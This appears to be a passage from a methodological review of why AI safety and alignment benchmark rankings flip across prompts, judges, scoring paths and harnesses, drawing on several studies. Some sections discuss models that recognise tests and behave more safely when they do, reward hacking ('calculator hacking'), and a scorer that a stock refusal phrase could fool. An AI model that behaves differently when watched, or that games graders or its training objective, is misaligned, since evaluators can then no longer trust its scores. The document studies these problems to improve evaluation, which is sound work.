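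Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, use wider margins that account for every comparison on a benchmark at once. They tested small open models on four capability benchmarks, with zero or two solved examples in the prompt. Of 270 pairs, 221 had the same clear winner in both settings, 16 clearly reversed, and 33 had no clear winner in at least one setting. Averaging the two settings would have hidden most of the reversals, because it produced a single significant winner for 15 of the 16 reversed pairs.

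### Several traits with different weights

Suppose safety consists of two traits, refusing openly harmful requests and resisting disguised ones. Model A has trait levels of 1.0 and 0.2, and model B has 0.4 and 0.9. One benchmark consists mostly of openly harmful requests and weights the traits 0.8 and 0.2. Another consists mostly of disguised requests and weights them 0.3 and 0.7.

| | Mostly open requests | Mostly disguised requests |
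|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84 | 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 |
| Model B | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50 | 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.75 |

Neither benchmark is wrong. A leads whenever the weight on open requests exceeds about 0.54, and someone has to decide which mixture matters. If A had been ahead on both traits, it would have led under any positive weights.

Benchmark designers often set the weights without meaning to, by collecting more questions of one kind. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so law counts almost six times as much in a plain average. A model that scored 80% in law and 50% in chemistry would narrowly beat one that scored 75% in both, but would trail it by 10 points if the two subjects counted equally.

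When a benchmark measures two traits, a difference in item loadings between regimes can reverse a ranking, which it cannot do with one trait. A judge that is unusually sensitive to one kind of failure raises the loadings of the items that provoke it, which changes how much each trait counts toward the overall score.

### Item parameters that differ between model families

Suppose model A scores 0.6 and model B scores 0.5, and a new judge lowers the intercept by 0.2. If the shift affects both models, the scores become 0.4 and 0.3, and A still leads. If it affects only A, because the judge misreads the way A's model family phrases refusals, A drops to 0.4 while B stays at 0.5, and the ranking reverses.

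DIF in a few items rarely has such a large effect. If 20 of 400 prompts each put A's family at a 40-point disadvantage, A's total falls by 2 points. That could reverse a near tie but not a ten-point lead. Items that favour A's family can also cancel out items that favour B's, so a benchmark may contain a lot of DIF and still rank the models correctly.

The equivalent problem in head-to-head comparisons is a judge's preference for particular models, often its own family. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) models the chance that judge r prefers A's answer to B's as

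P(A beats B) = σ(θ(A) − θ(B) + γ + κ(A, r) − κ(B, r)),

where σ is the logistic function, θ is ability, γ is the advantage of appearing first, and κ is the judge's affinity for a model. If A is better by 0.3 and the order of presentation has no effect, an impartial judge prefers A 57% of the time. A judge whose affinity for B is greater by 0.5 prefers A only 45% of the time. With only one judge, ability and affinity always appear added together, and no analysis of the scores can separate them.

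A prompt format can also affect one model far more than others. Llama-3.2-3B was involved in 15 of Li and Ni's 16 reversals. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no solved examples in the prompt and trailed it by 16.6 points with two. When Li and Ni presented the same two examples as earlier turns of the conversation rather than one block of text, Llama's accuracy rose from 67% to 89%, so the layout of the examples had lowered its accuracy much more than the examples themselves had.

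### Models scored in different regimes

The lenient and strict judges from the start of this section ranked A above B every time. Suppose instead that A's developer uses the strict judge and publishes a score of 50, while B's developer uses the lenient one and publishes 70. A reader comparing the two model cards would conclude that B is far ahead. The derivation no longer applies because the intercepts cancel only when they are the same for both models.

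Li and Ni measured this effect by comparing each model with itself. They split its 16 combinations of wording and answer order into two halves and treated the halves as competing models. When they averaged over the settings with and without solved examples, 18.7% of these comparisons produced a significant "winner". The rate fell to 3.6% when they required the same winner in each setting. More questions would not have prevented these false winners, because the difference came from the prompts.

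Mixed regimes can occur even on a single leaderboard. According to Truong and Koyejo, LiveCodeBench tested its older models on early sets of 713 or 880 programming problems and its newer ones on all 1,055. If the added problems are harder than the earlier ones, a plain average score favours the older models.

### Behaviour that changes with the regime

Sometimes the scores are right and the ranking reverses because the models behave differently in different settings. In an invented example, model A gives unsafe answers to 4% of prompts that look like a safety test, and model B to 6%. When the same requests appear in ordinary-looking conversations, the rates are 12% for A and 8% for B. Both models are less safe outside the obvious test, but the order reverses because A's rate rises more than B's, whereas equal increases would have preserved it.

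Recent models can often recognise a test. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. The models' AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

It is less clear how much recognising a test affects behaviour. In 2025 Abdelnabi and Salem manipulated models' internal representations of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that this changed safety-related behaviour by different amounts and in different directions depending on the model. A ranking can reverse only if models' scores change differently in this way. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies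 in which models that spontaneously mentioned being tested also refused more often. This is only a correlation, and an alarming prompt could cause both. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the causal evidence as mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted or removed remarks about being tested in the written reasoning of open-weight models and found little effect on benchmark results, whereas other researchers found that reasoning about a test made models less likely to act covertly.

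In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models 200 HarmBench prompts in several framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original prompts. Telling them that a grader would assess the response reduced this to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real reduced it to 12.2%. One model's compliance fell by 44 points, while a hypothetical framing raised Qwen2-7B's by 30. Differences of this size could easily reorder models. But test recognition cannot fully explain these shifts, because the models also became more cautious when told that the situation was real. Any added remark about the stakes may have that effect.

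*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's test results with how its models behaved after release. OpenAI took real conversations with an older model and had its successor write the next reply. For types of prohibited content whose frequency changed by at least half between releases, this method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. A standard set of difficult prompts was right 54% of the time, so it was wrong almost half the time about which of two successive models would misbehave more. One possible reason is that the models recognized the test. Another is that OpenAI had chosen those prompts because earlier models failed on them, which makes the prompts unrepresentative and may put the earlier models at a disadvantage.

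### Data that separate the causes

Published averages cannot show which cause is at work. The table lists the data that can.

| Cause | Data needed | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Repeated runs, and a paired test in each regime | The gap is not significant in at least one regime |
| Different weights on several traits | Item-level responses | A leads on one kind of item and B on another, in both regimes |
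| Item parameters that differ by family | Item-level responses from many models in each family | Items favour one family among models matched on the trait |
| Scores from different regimes | A crossed design | The models keep the same order whenever they share a regime |
| Changed behaviour | Stored responses, rescored by people who do not know the regime | The responses themselves differ in safety |

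In a crossed design, every model runs under every combination of conditions, so an analyst can see how much each condition affects the results. *EvalDetectBench* used one to check its own method. Six models each wrote transcripts of ordinary use, and all six judged whether the transcripts came from a test. The writer's identity explained 11% of the variance in the ratings, and every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the least test-like. A study that mixed transcripts from different writers could therefore rank the judges differently depending on the mixture.

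Changed behaviour is the hardest cause to distinguish from a measurement fault. In the invented example, A's unsafe rate rose from 4% to 12%, or from 16 to 48 of 400 prompts. The scores would be the same if A had behaved identically in both regimes and the judge in the second had misread 32 safe answers as unsafe. As with the prompts translated into ten languages, a DIF test could not distinguish the two explanations, so somebody has to read the responses.

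A poor scorer can also hide a real change. When Nayan and colleagues scored responses by searching for keywords, only 1 of 140 framing effects was significant. With a language model as the judge, the same experiment showed 21 significant effects.

Even when people confirm that the behaviour changed, whether the test is flawed depends on its purpose. If A is safer only when it recognises a test, the score accurately describes how A behaves in tests but is wrong as an estimate of how A will behave with customers.

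### Stable rankings and validity

Suppose a scorer marks a response safe whenever it contains "I can't help with that". A single trait, the habit of using stock refusals, might then affect the score on every item in the same way for every model. The benchmark would pass all the invariance tests, and its ranking would hold across prompts and languages. But it would still be a poor measure of harm, because a model can write the phrase and then give the instructions anyway. It can be just as hard to detect whether models recognize that they are being tested. If every model behaved more safely by the same amount whenever it noticed a test, the ranking would be correct but every score would overstate safety in ordinary use.

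Agreement with other benchmarks is weak evidence of validity, because they may share the same flaw. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues note that capability benchmarks might agree only because they all reflect model size and the amount of training data. They recommend testing predictions that would probably fail if the theory behind the test were wrong. Williams and colleagues made predictions of this kind about how often OpenAI's models would misbehave after release. Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in "calculator hacking", a form of cheating on the training objective, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

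## Changing the test settings on five alignment benchmarks

Anyone who runs a published benchmark still has to choose a prompt template, a way of generating answers and a rule for reading them. In *SafetyRepro*, Li and colleagues varied these choices and counted how often the ranking of three open models changed. The models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers compressed them to four bits per parameter to run them on a consumer graphics card.

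The five benchmarks were TruthfulQA, BBQ, XSTest, ToxiGen and CrowS-Pairs. ToxiGen covers implicit hate speech. CrowS-Pairs measures social bias by checking whether a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences. Every model got the same items, 292 from BBQ and 295 from each of the other benchmarks.

| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Prompt template | The bare question; a role ("You are a careful and honest assistant"); detailed multiple-choice instructions; a request to think step by step |
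| Decoding | Always the most probable next word; random choice at a temperature of 0.3; random choice at 0.7, which varies more |
| Solved examples in the prompt | 0, 3 or 5 |
| Scoring path | Extract the answer from the text the model writes; or compare the probabilities it assigns to a fixed set of answers |

The decoding setting doesn't affect the probabilities, so there are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 configurations with written answers and 4 × 3 = 12 with probabilities. CrowS-Pairs works only with probabilities, so it has 12 configurations, while the other four benchmarks have all 48. With three models, the full grid has 3 × (4 × 48 + 12) = 612 scores, one for each model on each benchmark in each configuration.

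### The flip rate

For a pair of models, let N₊ be the number of configurations in which the first scores higher, N₋ the number in which the second does, and |C| the number of all configurations. The flip rate is

min(N₊, N₋) / |C|,

the share of configurations that go against the majority order. For the least stable pair on TruthfulQA, 23 of 48 configurations went against the majority, a rate of 0.479. A minority can never exceed half, so the highest possible rate is 0.5 and this pair is close to it. Two evaluators who each picked one of the 48 configurations at random would disagree about which model was better roughly half the time.

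A flip rate of zero means that no two configurations in the grid rank the pair in strictly opposite orders. The pair may still tie in some configurations, and configurations outside the grid could reverse the order. The table shows the highest flip rate among the three pairs and, in brackets, how many of the six possible orders of the three models occurred.

| Benchmark | All configurations | Best-documented settings | Written answers only | Probabilities only |
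|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.479 (5) | 0.407 (4) | 0.361 (4) | 0 (1) |
| BBQ | 0.438 (4) | 0.407 (3) | 0.250 (3) | 0.083 (2) |
| ToxiGen | 0.354 (5) | 0.444 (4) | 0.361 (5) | 0.417 (3) |
| XSTest | 0.292 (6) | 0.333 (5) | 0.361 (6) | 0.167 (3) |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.250 (3) | 0 (2) | – | 0.250 (3) |

Li and colleagues left the step-by-step template and the temperature of 0.7 out of the best-documented settings because they found no benchmark or evaluation package that uses either by default on these tests. They kept the temperature of 0.3, although it isn't a published default either. With these settings, CrowS-Pairs has a flip rate of zero but two different model orders. That can happen only if two models tied under at least one setting, since the list of orders breaks ties alphabetically.

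All six possible orders of the three models appear on XSTest, so an evaluator could make any model look best or worst without using an unusual configuration. One of the six appears only at a temperature of 0.7. Kendall's tau would average 0 for unrelated rankings. Between rankings from different configurations, it averaged only 0.05 on TruthfulQA and between 0.13 and 0.16 on BBQ, ToxiGen and XSTest. Rankings were steadier on CrowS-Pairs, where it averaged 0.63.

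Li and colleagues also split the variance of the scores from written answers. On BBQ, the settings accounted for 35% and the choice of model for 9%. TruthfulQA was the only benchmark where the choice of model accounted for more than the settings. These percentages are of little use for judging how stable the rankings are, because rankings depend on interactions between model and setting. Interactions made up 41–54% of the variance, but that figure includes interactions between two settings, such as template and decoding, which don't change the order of the models.

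### Written answers and answer probabilities

A model can write one answer while giving a higher probability to another, so the two scoring paths arguably measure different things. If so, some of the flips show only that two different tests disagree. Li and colleagues checked this by calculating the flip rate within each path. On TruthfulQA, all 12 configurations that used probabilities gave the same order, with Mistral first, Qwen second and Yi last. The 36 configurations that used written answers still produced four orders and a flip rate of 0.361. The comparison is a little uneven, because 36 configurations offer more chances for a flip than 12.

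With the bare template and no examples, Yi ranked first on TruthfulQA when scored on its written answers and last when scored on the probabilities it assigned to fixed answers. Qwen's score there moved by as much as 46.8 points when only the scoring method changed. Perhaps assigning a high probability to a true answer and writing one are separate traits, and Yi is better at the second. Or the fixed answers may be a poor match for Yi's style. Three models are far too few to fit a factor model or an IRT model, so the data can't distinguish these explanations.

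On ToxiGen and XSTest, written answers alone give flip rates at least as high as the full grid does, so mixing the two paths does not explain the results. On XSTest, written answers alone also produce all six possible orders.

Even naming the scoring path may not be enough to reproduce a score. Li and colleagues ran Qwen through three evaluation packages with nominally the same settings. On TruthfulQA it scored 46.0% in lm-evaluation-harness, 61.7% in HELM and 67.7% in Inspect. Only HELM and Inspect covered BBQ, where the order reversed and Qwen scored much higher in HELM (91.0%) than in Inspect (68.3%). Each package drew its own 300 items, which may account for a little of these gaps. More importantly, this part of the study tested only one model, so nobody knows whether the packages would have ranked two models differently.

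### How much of the instability is real

The flip rate treats a change of order by a single item the same as one by 20 points. With 295 items, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so noise could decide the order of any two models with close scores. If two models were equally good and a coin toss decided which came out ahead in each of 48 configurations, their expected flip rate would be about 0.44, the same as the least stable pair on BBQ. Real configurations share items and settings, so their results are not independent tosses. Still, a rate near 0.5 is what we would expect from a tie and is not evidence of large reversals. Reporting the highest rate among three pairs raises the figure further.

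Random decoding also adds noise. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the prompts drew a refusal in some runs and compliance in others. Li and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging each randomly decoded score over five seeds.

Repeated tests support the TruthfulQA result more strongly than the flip rate alone does. Li and colleagues repeated four of the configurations on three random subsets of about 236 items, and each configuration ranked the models in the same order every time, apart from one exact tie. With the bare template and written answers, at least 15 points separated each model from the next, which is too much to be noise. The gaps in the other three configurations were mostly between 2 and 8 points, so the opposite order is less certain.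 Any two subsets also shared about four-fifths of their items, so they were more likely to agree than fresh samples would be. Li and colleagues did not test each configuration for significance. Li and Ni, who required a clear winner in both of their settings, found reversals in only about 6% of pairs.

I would put less weight on XSTest.

The scorer apparently searched the output for a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", or compared the probabilities of fixed options. XSTest is meant to measure whether models refuse harmless prompts, but labelling a prompt correctly is a different skill from answering it. Some configurations also seem to have kept the test from working, since the lowest score for all three models on both XSTest and ToxiGen was exactly 50.5%, about what a model would get by giving every item the same label.

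The instability on XSTest may also be specific to small models. Li and colleagues tested larger versions of Qwen and Yi, with 32 and 34 billion parameters, in four configurations. On XSTest, the gap between the best and worst score shrank from 34.6 points to 6.8 for Qwen and from 13.9 to 2.0 for Yi. Scores on ToxiGen also became more stable. On TruthfulQA, the gap grew from 49.4 to 63.1 points for Qwen and from 21.7 to 27.5 for Yi, so size alone is evidently not enough to stabilize scores there. The gaps on BBQ grew slightly. Even where the gaps shrank, models with similar scores can still switch ranks.

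Li and colleagues concede most of these limits. They make no claims about closed models, jailbreak tests or longer conversations, and they call the benchmarks "alignment-related" because "safety" would overstate what the benchmarks measure. They also chose the settings by hand, so the 48 configurations are not a sample of what evaluators do in practice, and 0.479 is not the probability that a published ranking is wrong.

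The study's code had eight errors before the final run. The worst cut off the end of long prompts, including the question itself, and correcting the errors changed some scores by as much as 51 points. *Auditing the Audit*, a 2026 conference paper, describes similar traps, such as a prompt change that has no effect and gives no warning. Its self-audit covered five safety benchmarks and two open models, and none of the ten benchmark-model combinations passed every check.

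Li and colleagues conclude that the claim "model A is safer than model B" describes each model together with its test harness, and they propose a disclosure card to record both. The evidence supports that conclusion for these small models on TruthfulQA.

### Option order, typos and quotation marks

Researchers knew about the problem from capability tests. In 2024, Alzahrani and colleagues traced the large rank changes on MMLU to the order of the options, the symbols that label them and the scoring method. When the correct answer was always option A, Llama2-7b's accuracy rose from 42% to 66%, and when it was always D, accuracy fell to 23%. Llama2-7b-chat, the version trained for conversation, was biased towards B. A test whose correct answers were unevenly spread across the options would therefore give one of the two models an advantage unrelated to knowledge.

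Yi-6b fell from third place to seventh or eighth when rare symbols replaced the letters A to D, or when the model scored each answer without seeing the others. Mistral-7b never moved by more than two places. Small wording changes, such as "Correct Answer:" in place of "Answer:", hardly affected the ranking. Alzahrani and colleagues recommend showing the model all the options but comparing the probabilities of the full answers. This method reduced the bias towards particular letters but did not remove it.

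In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of small changes on eight benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. They added typos, split words, paraphrased questions or padded the prompt with quotation marks and blank lines. A language-model judge checked 2,400 prompts with the riskiest changes and found only five that had lost information needed for the answer.

A single change to the test settings altered the order of six open models in 63% of cases. That figure counts any change of order, even a swap between two models a fraction of a point apart, so the rank correlations are more informative. Among six models, one swap between neighbours gives a Spearman correlation of 0.94. Without solved examples in the prompt, splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave average correlations of 0.87 to 0.91, not much lower than the value for one swap. Padding with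 quotation marks or blank lines gave 0.63 to 0.67. Padding also lowered some models' scores far more than others'. The worst kind lowered Llama 3.1-8B's score by an average of 21.6 points and Qwen-32B's by only 5.4.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two commercial models left out of the ranking comparison, were also sensitive. The most harmful change to individual words lowered GPT-5's scores by an average of 9.3 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.5. The study asked for an answer letter on all its multiple-choice tests, and TruthfulQA was one of its steadier benchmarks. That fits the finding in *SafetyRepro* that part of TruthfulQA's instability comes from switching the scoring path.

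### Repairing eight cybersecurity benchmarks

Models moved by up to seven places in the rankings when Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) standardised the test settings on eight cybersecurity benchmarks, which measure security knowledge and analysis rather than safety. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* covers ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 48,662 questions. The researchers first followed each benchmark's own procedure, then used one harness that standardised the prompts, decoding and scoring wherever the task allowed.

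Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. The Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings was between 0.42 and 0.73 on six benchmarks, 0.03 on SecEval and −0.47 on MMLU's 100 computer security questions. On those 100 questions, all four models specialised for cybersecurity fell three to seven places. A company choosing a security model from the original ranking might have paid for a specialisation that made no difference.

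Berriche and colleagues tested for noise more directly than *SafetyRepro* did. They resampled the questions 5,000 times, and each of the 35 rank changes of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. The test probably somewhat overstates the certainty, because it resampled only the new scores and treated the original ranking as fixed. It also leaves out variation between repeated runs of the same model.

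Many of the changes came from runs that had plainly failed. On RedSage-Bench, the official settings stopped each answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, so it was cut off before giving an answer, and fixing this raised its score by 85.9 points. On another task, the scorer could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, and the official rule ignored unreadable answers, so Gemma-4 scored 100%. Counting unreadable answers as wrong would have given it 0.2%. Anyone who reads the raw output or checks the share of unreadable answers can easily find such errors, but a published score does not reveal them.

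RedSage-Bench also has the clearest reversal between scoring paths. After Berriche and colleagues removed the faulty stopping rule, Qwen3.6 led Gemma-4 by 40 points on the 30,000 questions (85.9% to 45.7%) when written answers were scored with a simple text-matching rule, but trailed by 27 points (59.2% to 86.6%) when scoring compared probabilities. Under the standardised harness, which uses a language model to score the written answers, both models average about 87% across the benchmark's five parts.

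## Exchanging prompts and judges among five harm benchmarks

Two harm benchmarks may rate the same model differently because their prompts differ or because their scorers do. Published scores cannot show which, because each benchmark normally uses its own prompts with its own scorer. Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated and recombined the prompts and scorers of HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. All five benchmarks base their harm categories on the usage policies of large AI companies, so one might expect their results to agree.

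### Twenty-five combinations

Each benchmark supplied a prompt set and a scorer, and every scorer graded the responses to every prompt set, giving 25 combinations. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested 13 open models. Four are widely used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Three are "abliterated" variants, modified to remove the tendency to refuse. The other six are popular fine-tuned versions, some specialised in finance or medicine.

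Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded that saved answer, so swapping scorers changes only the grading. Swapping prompts while keeping the scorer also changes the answers, which makes differences in scores harder to interpret. For example, a model may be more willing to help with fraud than with malware, in which case two different scores can both be right.

The answers to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts show how much the grading alone can matter.

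| Scorer | Judge model | What it looks for | Share of answers marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | A specific and convincing answer | 45% |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | Anything of ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | A score of 4 or 5 for violating policy | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | Specific harmful details | 12% |

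The ForbiddenQuestions scorer marked nearly everything unsafe on the other prompt sets too. Its scores barely differ between models, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of their model comparison.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured disagreement by the standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate. The median was 15.5 percentage points when they swapped scorers and 9.9 when they swapped prompt sets. These figures must exclude the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, because including it would more than double the spread among the rates in the table. Scorers mattered more than prompts for 8 of the 13 models, with p = 0.05 on a one-sided test. They call this result suggestive, but even that may be too strong, because several of the models are variants of the same base model and so are not independent.

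JailbreakBench's scorer varied least across prompt sets (0.056), which Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute to its strict threshold. A simpler explanation is that when a scorer flags few answers, the share it flags has little room to vary. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer would look stable because it flags many. Scorers disagreed most on HarmEval's prompts (0.197). Its developers used an automatic filter to select prompts with toxic wording, and such prompts don't necessarily have a clear line between safe and unsafe answers.

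We can't tell from these spreads whether a ranking changed. The 0.155 figure combines a scorer's overall severity with how that severity varies between models. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on splitting the variation in ratings by source, treats these as separate components.

### Movement in the middle of the ranking

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also ranked the 13 models under each combination, from 1 for the least safe to 13 for the safest. Gemma-2-IT stayed between ranks 11 and 13, and two of the three abliterated models stayed between 1 and 4. Ranks in the middle varied much more. WiroAI-Finance moved across nine positions, and two other specialised models, Meditron3 and Llama-Finance-8B, each moved across six.

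The top and bottom of any ranking tend to look more stable than the middle because a model in first or last place can move in only one direction. Abliterated models also refuse so little that any reasonable scorer should put them near the bottom. Noise may explain some of the movement in the middle, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell neither report the score gaps behind these rank changes nor test them for significance. Still, noise could move a model nine positions only if most of the models in between were nearly tied.

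Specialised training may be another reason. If a finance model gives financial advice more readily than its base model does, its rank will depend on how many such requests a benchmark contains. The published ranks can't confirm this because they combine the effects of changing the scorer and changing the prompts. The saved scores could be used to rank the models again with the prompts fixed, which would separate the two effects.

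### The multitrait-multimethod test

If two benchmarks both measure willingness to help with fraud, they should rank models similarly on their fraud prompts. But the rankings could also be similar just because some models refuse everything and others refuse nothing. To check for this kind of problem, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and correlating all the scores with one another.

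In Campbell and Fiske's invented example, measurements of the same trait by two methods correlate at 0.57. Measurements of two different traits correlate at 0.51 when they share a method and at 0.22 when they don't, and the gap comes from sharing a method. Campbell and Fiske ask that the same-trait correlation be well above zero and exceed both of the others, and that the traits relate to each other in the same pattern under every method.

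Khan and Hadfield-Menell treated ten categories of harm as the traits and the benchmarks as the methods. For each category, they measured how well different benchmarks agreed on the ranking of models, and how well each benchmark's ranking for that category matched its rankings for other categories. A category passes if the first figure in its row is higher.

| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
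|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Four of the ten categories pass, three of them by less than 0.01, and another three fail by less than 0.03. These margins mean very little with 13 models, since a single correlation of 0.84 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.95. Averaging over several pairs of benchmarks reduces this uncertainty only a little, because every pair uses the same 13 models. The top seven categories are better described as undecided than as passes or failures.

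The test gave much clearer results in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Occupational Profiling*, where three language models rated 1,626 occupations on six types of vocational interest. The average correlation was 0.949 between different models' ratings of the same interest and −0.057 between the same model's ratings of different interests.

Failing this comparison is also less serious than it sounds, because Campbell and Fiske thought that most psychological measures would fail it. They considered the comparison with different traits measured by different methods more generally relevant, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell do not report it. It would help explain why the correlations between categories within a benchmark are so high. If the reason is that some models comply with almost anything, fraud scores on one benchmark should also correlate strongly with malware scores on another. That correlation should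 be much weaker if the reason is that each scorer has its own quirks.

Campbell and Fiske also wanted the methods to be independent. Three of the five scorers use GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so some of the agreement between benchmarks may come from the judge. Scoring seems to have a similar effect elsewhere. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that, among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two benchmarks ranked models more similarly if both used a language model as the judge. After accounting for this, measuring the same concept made no further difference to how similarly they ranked models.

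### What a shared label can show

Privacy, political campaigning and hate fail by much wider margins, between 0.33 and 0.40. Random error could be partly responsible. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) criticises the original method for using observed correlations, which contain measurement error, and for having no significance tests. It replaces the method with a factor model fitted to data on 18,047 school students, but 13 language models are too few to fit such a model.

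A rough calculation suggests that random error doesn't fully explain the low correlation between benchmarks on privacy. Random error limits how strongly scores can correlate with anything. Privacy scores correlate at 0.685 with other categories in the same benchmark, so at least 0.685², or about 0.47, of their variance should not be random error. Two benchmarks that measured the same privacy trait this imprecisely should still correlate at about 0.47, but they correlate at 0.29. This is only a guide, because the calculation treats averages as if they came from a single pair of benchmarks.

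Something else probably separates the privacy rankings, but the test cannot identify it because Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched the categories only by label. Among the prompts on which scorers disagreed most, they found questions about how to use surveillance cameras to obtain private information and questions about how a person might react to learning that someone had collected their travel history without consent. Both kinds concern privacy, but a careful model could answer the second and refuse the first.

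The scorers also use different criteria for what counts as unsafe. If a model declines a request but explains the issue behind it, a scorer that checks for ethical concerns may mark the answer unsafe, while one that checks for usable steps marks it safe. Low agreement on privacy could therefore mean that the benchmarks' prompts cover different things, or that their scorers grade similar answers differently. Comparing the privacy rankings from all the prompt sets under a single scorer would help distinguish these explanations.

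Agreement between rankings is also weak evidence that benchmarks with the same label measure the same thing. Differences in how readily models comply with requests in general could produce the high correlation for fraud even if the benchmarks cover quite different kinds of fraud.

### Twelve sets of instructions for one judge

Swapping a scorer in the crossed study can change the judge model, the rubric, the scale and the threshold at once. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) changed only the judge's instructions in its main experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded six models' answers to the 400 HarmBench prompts under 12 versions of the instructions. The versions varied in whether they asked for a claim-by-claim or an overall assessment, and in whether they gave the judge the role of an experienced safety expert. Each of the four combinations came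 in three wordings, and all 12 versions defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour.

DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. Most of the variation came from the wording rather than from the kind of assessment or the role. For example, changing the judge's description from "senior AI safety evaluator" to "seasoned content safety specialist", along with a few other phrases, raised DeepSeek's rate from 15.3% to 33.3%.

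The ranking changed much less than the rates did. Kendall's tau between versions averaged 0.89, so any two versions ordered, on average, fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models differently. Apart from ties, nine of the 12 versions produced the same order, from safest to least safe: MiniMax M2, GPT-4.1, Kimi K2.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3. The other three each swapped one pair of neighbours.

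All three reversals were narrow. GLM-5 came out safer than Sonnet under two versions, by 1.8 and 0.2 points, and Sonnet came out safer than Kimi under one, by 0.6 points. The largest gap is about seven answers. Zhang reports that GLM-5 and Sonnet changed places in 83.6% of random resamples of the prompts. But a resample counts if the order differs between any two of the 12 versions, so nearly tied models have many chances to change places. A rule that required a significant gap in each direction would probably reject all three reversals.

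The wording affected some models more than others. On the same answers, the gap between GLM-5 and Sonnet ranged from 7.2 points in Sonnet's favour to 1.8 points in GLM-5's. Of the two ends of the ranking, only DeepSeek's was stable, though Zhang describes both as stable. GPT-4.1 and MiniMax tied under one version and changed places in 51.5% of the resamples.

Copyright requests account for most of the instability. The rate of harmful answers to them varied by 39.6 points across the 12 versions, and no other category varied by more than 5.4. The rate for harassment was zero in every version. A quarter of HarmBench's prompts concern copyright, so that category alone could shift the total by about 10 points, while the other six together could shift it by less than 3.

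Zhang suggests that answers such as paraphrases of a protected text are open to interpretation. The definition of harm may also be a problem, because a page from a novel is not "actionable information" in any ordinary sense, which leaves it unclear whether copying one is harmful. A version of the definition that treats copying as harmful gives copyright more weight in the total, so a model's rank depends more on how readily it reproduces protected text.

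In a supplementary experiment, Zhang divided the 12 versions among three judge models, and the average tau fell to 0.74. The largest swing in any model's rate hardly changed (25.0 points), and the average swing shrank, so rankings can evidently become less stable even when rates become more stable on average. The experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from the judge models, because GLM-5, the harshest judge, graded only the third wording of each combination, which had usually produced the highest rates with Sonnet as well.

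### How well judge models agree

Two judges can agree on most answers simply because most answers are safe. Suppose each judge marks 5% of answers unsafe and the two give the same label 92% of the time. If they assigned their labels at random, they would still agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of answers. Cohen's kappa measures the agreement beyond chance:

κ = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, so these judges are much less reliable than 92% suggests.

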